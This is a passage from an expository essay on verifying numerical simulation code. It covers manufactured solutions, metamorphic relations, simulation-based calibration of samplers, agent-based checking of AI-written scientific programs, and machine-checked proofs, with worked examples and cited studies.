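In *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Salari and Knupp (2000) used a blind test at Sandia to measure how well the method finds mistakes. According to Roache, Salari had written and verified a program for the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Knupp planted mistakes in it, and Salari tested each version without knowing what had changed. One of the 21 cases had no mistake.

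Salari found all ten mistakes that would have affected accuracy and several less serious ones, but missed several formal mistakes. Some of the other cases involved errors outside the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or a mistake in processing the results.

Ten out of ten is a strong result, but the sample is small. By the formula for a series of passes, the method could still miss up to 26% of such mistakes, and this limit applies to real programs only if Knupp's mistakes resemble the ones programmers make. The undetected mistakes did not surprise Roache, because the method finds only faults that change the converged answer. A mistake that makes an iterative solver take ten times as many steps could go undetected. Roache regards this as a matter of efficiency, but such a mistake can make a program useless on large problems.

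The order test also misses any fault whose error shrinks as fast as the method's own. Doubling every error in the correct program's column, for example, would still give an order of 2. Mousseau, Krueger and Hassan (2019), in *Rigorous Code Verification*, propose an additional tool to use alongside manufactured solutions. A simple safeguard is to compare both the size of the errors and the rate at which they shrink with what theory predicts.

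An unsuitable manufactured solution can also make the order of accuracy look too high. Some methods are third-order for linear equations but only second-order for nonlinear ones. If the solution is a constant plus a tiny ripple, the nonlinear part of the equation has almost no effect, and the program appears third-order.

Manufactured solutions take work because the program must accept an arbitrary source term, and every option that changes the equations requires a new source term. Roache quotes William Rider, an experienced reviewer, who objects that source terms are difficult to derive and prone to error. Symbolic algebra software now does most of the derivation, and Roache replies that one good manufactured solution can replace ten simplified classical problems. The method is harder to apply to solutions with sudden jumps, such as shock waves, although researchers have made progress on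 these.

Roache also claims that this kind of verification can be finished. Once a program has passed the test with a solution that uses every term, testing it on simpler problems is nearly pointless. That makes sense for a program that stays the same for years. But a language model may write a new program for each problem, so the developer has to repeat the test for each one.

Verification specialists generally trust these tests more than comparison with another program. According to the documentation for Nalu, a fluid-flow code, comparison between codes is not rigorous. Trucano and colleagues warn against relying on an unverified reference, as does Roy.

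Passing a manufactured-solution test does not show that a later run is accurate. A grid that is fine enough for a smooth sine wave may be far too coarse for the real problem, so the developer still has to estimate the discretization error for that problem. A reference solver can help because it can run the real problem.

### Relations between runs

Many programs don't solve differential equations, and some can't accept a source term. *Metamorphic testing* applies more widely. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a way whose effect is known, and runs it again. The known relationship between the two outputs is a *metamorphic relation*. For example, sin(π − x) equals sin x, so a tester can check that a sine function gives matching results for x and π − x without knowing the correct value.

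For the two spins, doubling both J and h should double the energy, because it doubles every entry in the table for H. Doubling only the field should lower the energy. It should also make no difference if J and 2h swap values, since the formula E₀ = −√(J² + 4h²) treats them alike. Applied to the eight seeded faults from the earlier test, starting from J = 1 and h = 1, these relations give the following results:

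| Relation | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| Doubling J and h doubles the energy | Uses J² in place of J |
| Doubling h lowers the energy | Leaves out the field on both spins; returns the second-lowest energy |
| Swapping J and 2h leaves the energy unchanged | All six that affect the energy |

The first relation detects a fault that comparison with a reference at J = 1 would miss at any tolerance. But the first two relations together detect only three of the eight faults. The third does much better because it is derived from the formula, and anyone who has the formula could use it to check the energy directly. On harder problems, testers usually have only weak relations like the first two.

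The two sign reversals don't change the energy, so no relation between energies can detect them, but a relation between the energy and another output can. The magnetization should equal the rate at which the energy falls as the field rises. If the program reverses the sign of the field, its energy falls from −1.4001 at h = 0.49 to −1.4284 at h = 0.51, which implies a magnetization of 1.41, but the program outputs −1.41. The same check with J and Z₁Z₂ detects the reversed coupling. Neither check needs a reference value for the magnetization or Z₁Z₂.

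A wrong program can satisfy many relations. One that prints the energy per spin, −0.7071 instead of −1.4142, passes all three tests in the table. Conservation checks have the same limitation. In a perfectly insulated rod the total heat stays constant, and a program with twice the right conductivity can conserve it to the last digit while spreading it twice as fast. Agents often treat such checks as stronger evidence than they are, as they did in the finite element study.

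As with comparisons between programs, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. A satisfied relation is useful mainly if the mistakes the developer is worried about would have violated it, which the developer can check by deliberately adding such mistakes to the code.

### Testing a sampler on simulated data

Programs that draw random samples need a different test, because a correct program gives different draws each time. *Simulation-based calibration* tests programs that estimate unknown parameters from data. It requires a statistical model with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before anyone sees the data.

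1. Draw a parameter value θ from the prior.
2. Use the model to simulate a set of data with that value.
3. Give the data to the sampler and collect L nearly independent draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than θ.
5. Repeat all of this several hundred times.

If the sampler is correct, then for any given data set, θ and the L draws all come from the same distribution, so θ is equally likely to be the smallest of them, the second smallest, and so on. Over many repetitions, the number of draws below θ should take each value from 0 to L about equally often.

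Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data are a single measurement y of θ with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Correct posterior draws have mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so their standard deviation is about 0.71. A common mistake is to pass the variance to a library function that takes the standard deviation. The draws then have a standard deviation of 0.5 but still the right mean, so a comparison of means passes.

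Calibration reveals the mistake because θ now lands too often at the edges of the draws. With many draws, θ should fall outside the middle 90% of them in 10% of repetitions. With the faulty program this happens in 24%, or about 49 times in 200 instead of 20. If the draws were too spread out, θ would land too often near the middle, and a consistent bias would push it towards one end. Bai and Ho used this test to find the biased covariance in their rewrite of bayesm.

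A sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior still passes, because θ and the draws again come from the same distribution and every count is equally common. To catch this, the check can rank a quantity that also depends on the data, such as how probable each parameter value makes the measurement. The true θ will usually make the measurement more probable than a random draw from the prior does.

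Calibration also can't reveal a misunderstanding of the model that is built into both the simulator and the sampler. It tests performance averaged over the prior, so a sampler that gets stuck on one unusual kind of data may still pass. That matters if the user's data are of that kind.

### What automated checks add

For Fung's paper, an AI system produced the initial code, figures and manuscript from a single prompt that required validation of every part. Each result had to agree with an exact solution, a manufactured solution, a convergence study or an independent numerical calculation.

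A quantum particle on a spring has energies of exactly ½, 1½, 2½ and so on. The largest error in the first six levels was 0.00034 on the finest grid, and the measured order of convergence was about 2.00 for the first four. Two methods for the heat equation gave orders of 1.99 and 2.00, as theory predicts for the way Fung refined the grids. This was a single demonstration on textbook problems, so it shows that an AI system can set up and pass such checks but does not measure how often the checks catch wrong code.

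Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, tried to measure this. One agent turns a plain-language request into a specification that lists the equations, the boundary and starting conditions, the quantities to compute and the tolerance. Before any code runs, a second agent, the Judge, checks that the units are consistent, that the problem has one stable solution and that the proposed method will converge to it. A third agent then writes and runs the program, and the Judge substitutes the result into the equations and checks conservation laws, symmetries and physical limits. If the Judge rejects something, the system can redesign the calculation up to three times.

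Twelve scientists from 12 institutions each submitted six problems they had already solved. An independent coordinator collected all 72 before the system ran any of them. With the Judge, the system solved 64 (89%), compared with 53% without it. On the 24 hardest problems, it solved 79% with the Judge and 29% without it.

| Outcome with the Judge | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct, no warning | 58 |
| Correct, but with a quality warning | 6 |
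| Rightly rejected as having no well-defined solution | 3 |
| Rejected because the request was ambiguous | 2 |
| Ran out of memory | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 1 |

Judging from the table, the Judge seems to have helped mainly by turning wrong answers into right ones or refusals. Yang also combined these tasks with 12 development problems and 50 inputs designed to cause trouble, for a total of 134 cases. Without the Judge, 56 of them gave plausible but wrong answers. The checks before execution dealt with 48 of these, and the checks on the output caught six of the remaining eight. That is a good detection rate for general physical checks, but the sample is tiny.

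The two failures that got through were both at *bifurcations*, where a problem goes from having one solution to having several. A column under a heavy load is a typical case. In a simple model, its sideways bend x satisfies

μx − x³ = 0

where μ measures how far the load is above the critical value. If μ = 0.04, the solutions are 0, 0.2 and −0.2. A real column buckles to one side or the other, but a program that returns x = 0 satisfies the equation exactly and keeps the perfect symmetry of the original problem. The Lanczos program that returns the second-lowest energy of the two spins passes a residual test for the same reason. Yang suggests perturbing the problem slightly and solving it again, but has not tested this.

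There are several reasons for caution about the 89%. Yang founded the company that develops the system and is the paper's only author, though the coordinator and the 12 scientists had no connection to the company. A rejection by the Judge triggers a redesign, so the version without the Judge probably had fewer attempts, and some of the improvement may come from the retries. The system's error bounds hold only if the specification, which a language model writes, is right. For four of 20 deliberately ambiguous or incomplete requests, the specification had wrong equations. Yang says in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it caught 75%.

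The scientists also checked the answers against their own earlier results. The Judge can work without a reference, but measuring how well it works required 72 references.

*An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that applies 14 tests to each AI-written program that uses PETSc, a large library for solving equations on parallel computers. Four tests are pass-or-fail gates: the program must compile, run to the end, use memory safely and call the library correctly. The other ten cover accuracy, speed, choice of method, readability and the library's conventions. A language model judges six of those ten.

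These tests can catch faults that leave the output unchanged, such as writing outside an array or using an outdated way of handling errors. But to check numerical accuracy, the framework still relies on outputs from handwritten reference programs. The accuracy score is e^(−ε/τ), where ε is the relative error and τ is the tolerance, 0.001 by default. A program that is off by 0.1% scores 0.37, and one off by 1% scores almost zero. This sliding score avoids the sharp cutoff of a pass-or-fail test, but someone still has to choose τ and trust the reference.

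Zhang and colleagues gave six problems to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model had three attempts at each problem and no chance to fix errors. Of the 54 programs, 25 failed to compile or crashed. None of the nine attempts at a two-dimensional flow problem ran. These models are several generations old, and the compiler's error messages would have helped them a lot if they had been allowed to revise their code.

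All 29 programs that ran also passed the checks on memory and library calls, so the experiment gives no evidence of how many faults those two checks catch. The memory check used was also the weaker of the two that the framework supports. The most common problem was with conventions. Twenty of the 29 programs scored 0.30 for error handling, mostly because they did not use the method that PETSc has recommended since 2022. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the GPT-5.2 judge with Claude Opus 4.6, the scores for the same programs changed by 1.1 points on average. The two judges therefore agree, but their scores have not yet been compared with those of human PETSc experts.

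### What a machine-checked proof covers

A *machine-checked proof* can cover every input, whereas all the checks so far try a finite number of cases. Someone writes a precise statement about the program, and software called a proof assistant confirms each logical step from the program's text to the statement. Roache notes that the engineering body IEEE defined code verification in 1991 as "formal proof of program correctness".

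Oberkampf and colleagues' doubts about such proofs still seem reasonable for large simulation codes, but proofs for small solvers are feasible. In 2013 Sylvie Boldo and colleagues published a machine-checked proof for a short C program that solves the wave equation for a vibrating string. The proof bounds both the discretization error and the round-off error.

For the two-spin formula, such a proof has to account for rounding. It is fairly easy to prove that the lowest eigenvalue of H is −√(J² + 4h²) in exact arithmetic, but a program rounds after squaring, adding and taking the square root. Together these steps change the result by a fraction of at most about 2 × 2⁻⁵³, or 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A proof about the program would establish this limit for all J and h, whereas 299 passing random tests could only show that the program probably exceeds it on fewer than 1% of inputs.

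Trying to prove it would also reveal an exception. If J = 10²⁰⁰, the energy is about −10²⁰⁰, which double precision can store. But J² is 10⁴⁰⁰, which is too large, so the program returns minus infinity. Random tests with ordinary values would never find this. The statement cannot be proved until someone either changes the program or adds a condition that J and h are not too large or, because of a similar problem, too small.

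A proof also depends on assumptions. If it covers only the source code, the compiler and the processor can still introduce errors. A proof about discretization error may apply only to smooth solutions or small enough time steps, and the user has to check that the real problem meets those conditions.

Most importantly, somebody has to write the right statement to prove. A model that misreads the task can validly prove that its program solves the wrong equations. Even a correct statement may be too weak. If it requires only that the program return the lowest energy of the two spins, a program that reverses the sign of the field satisfies it for every J and h.
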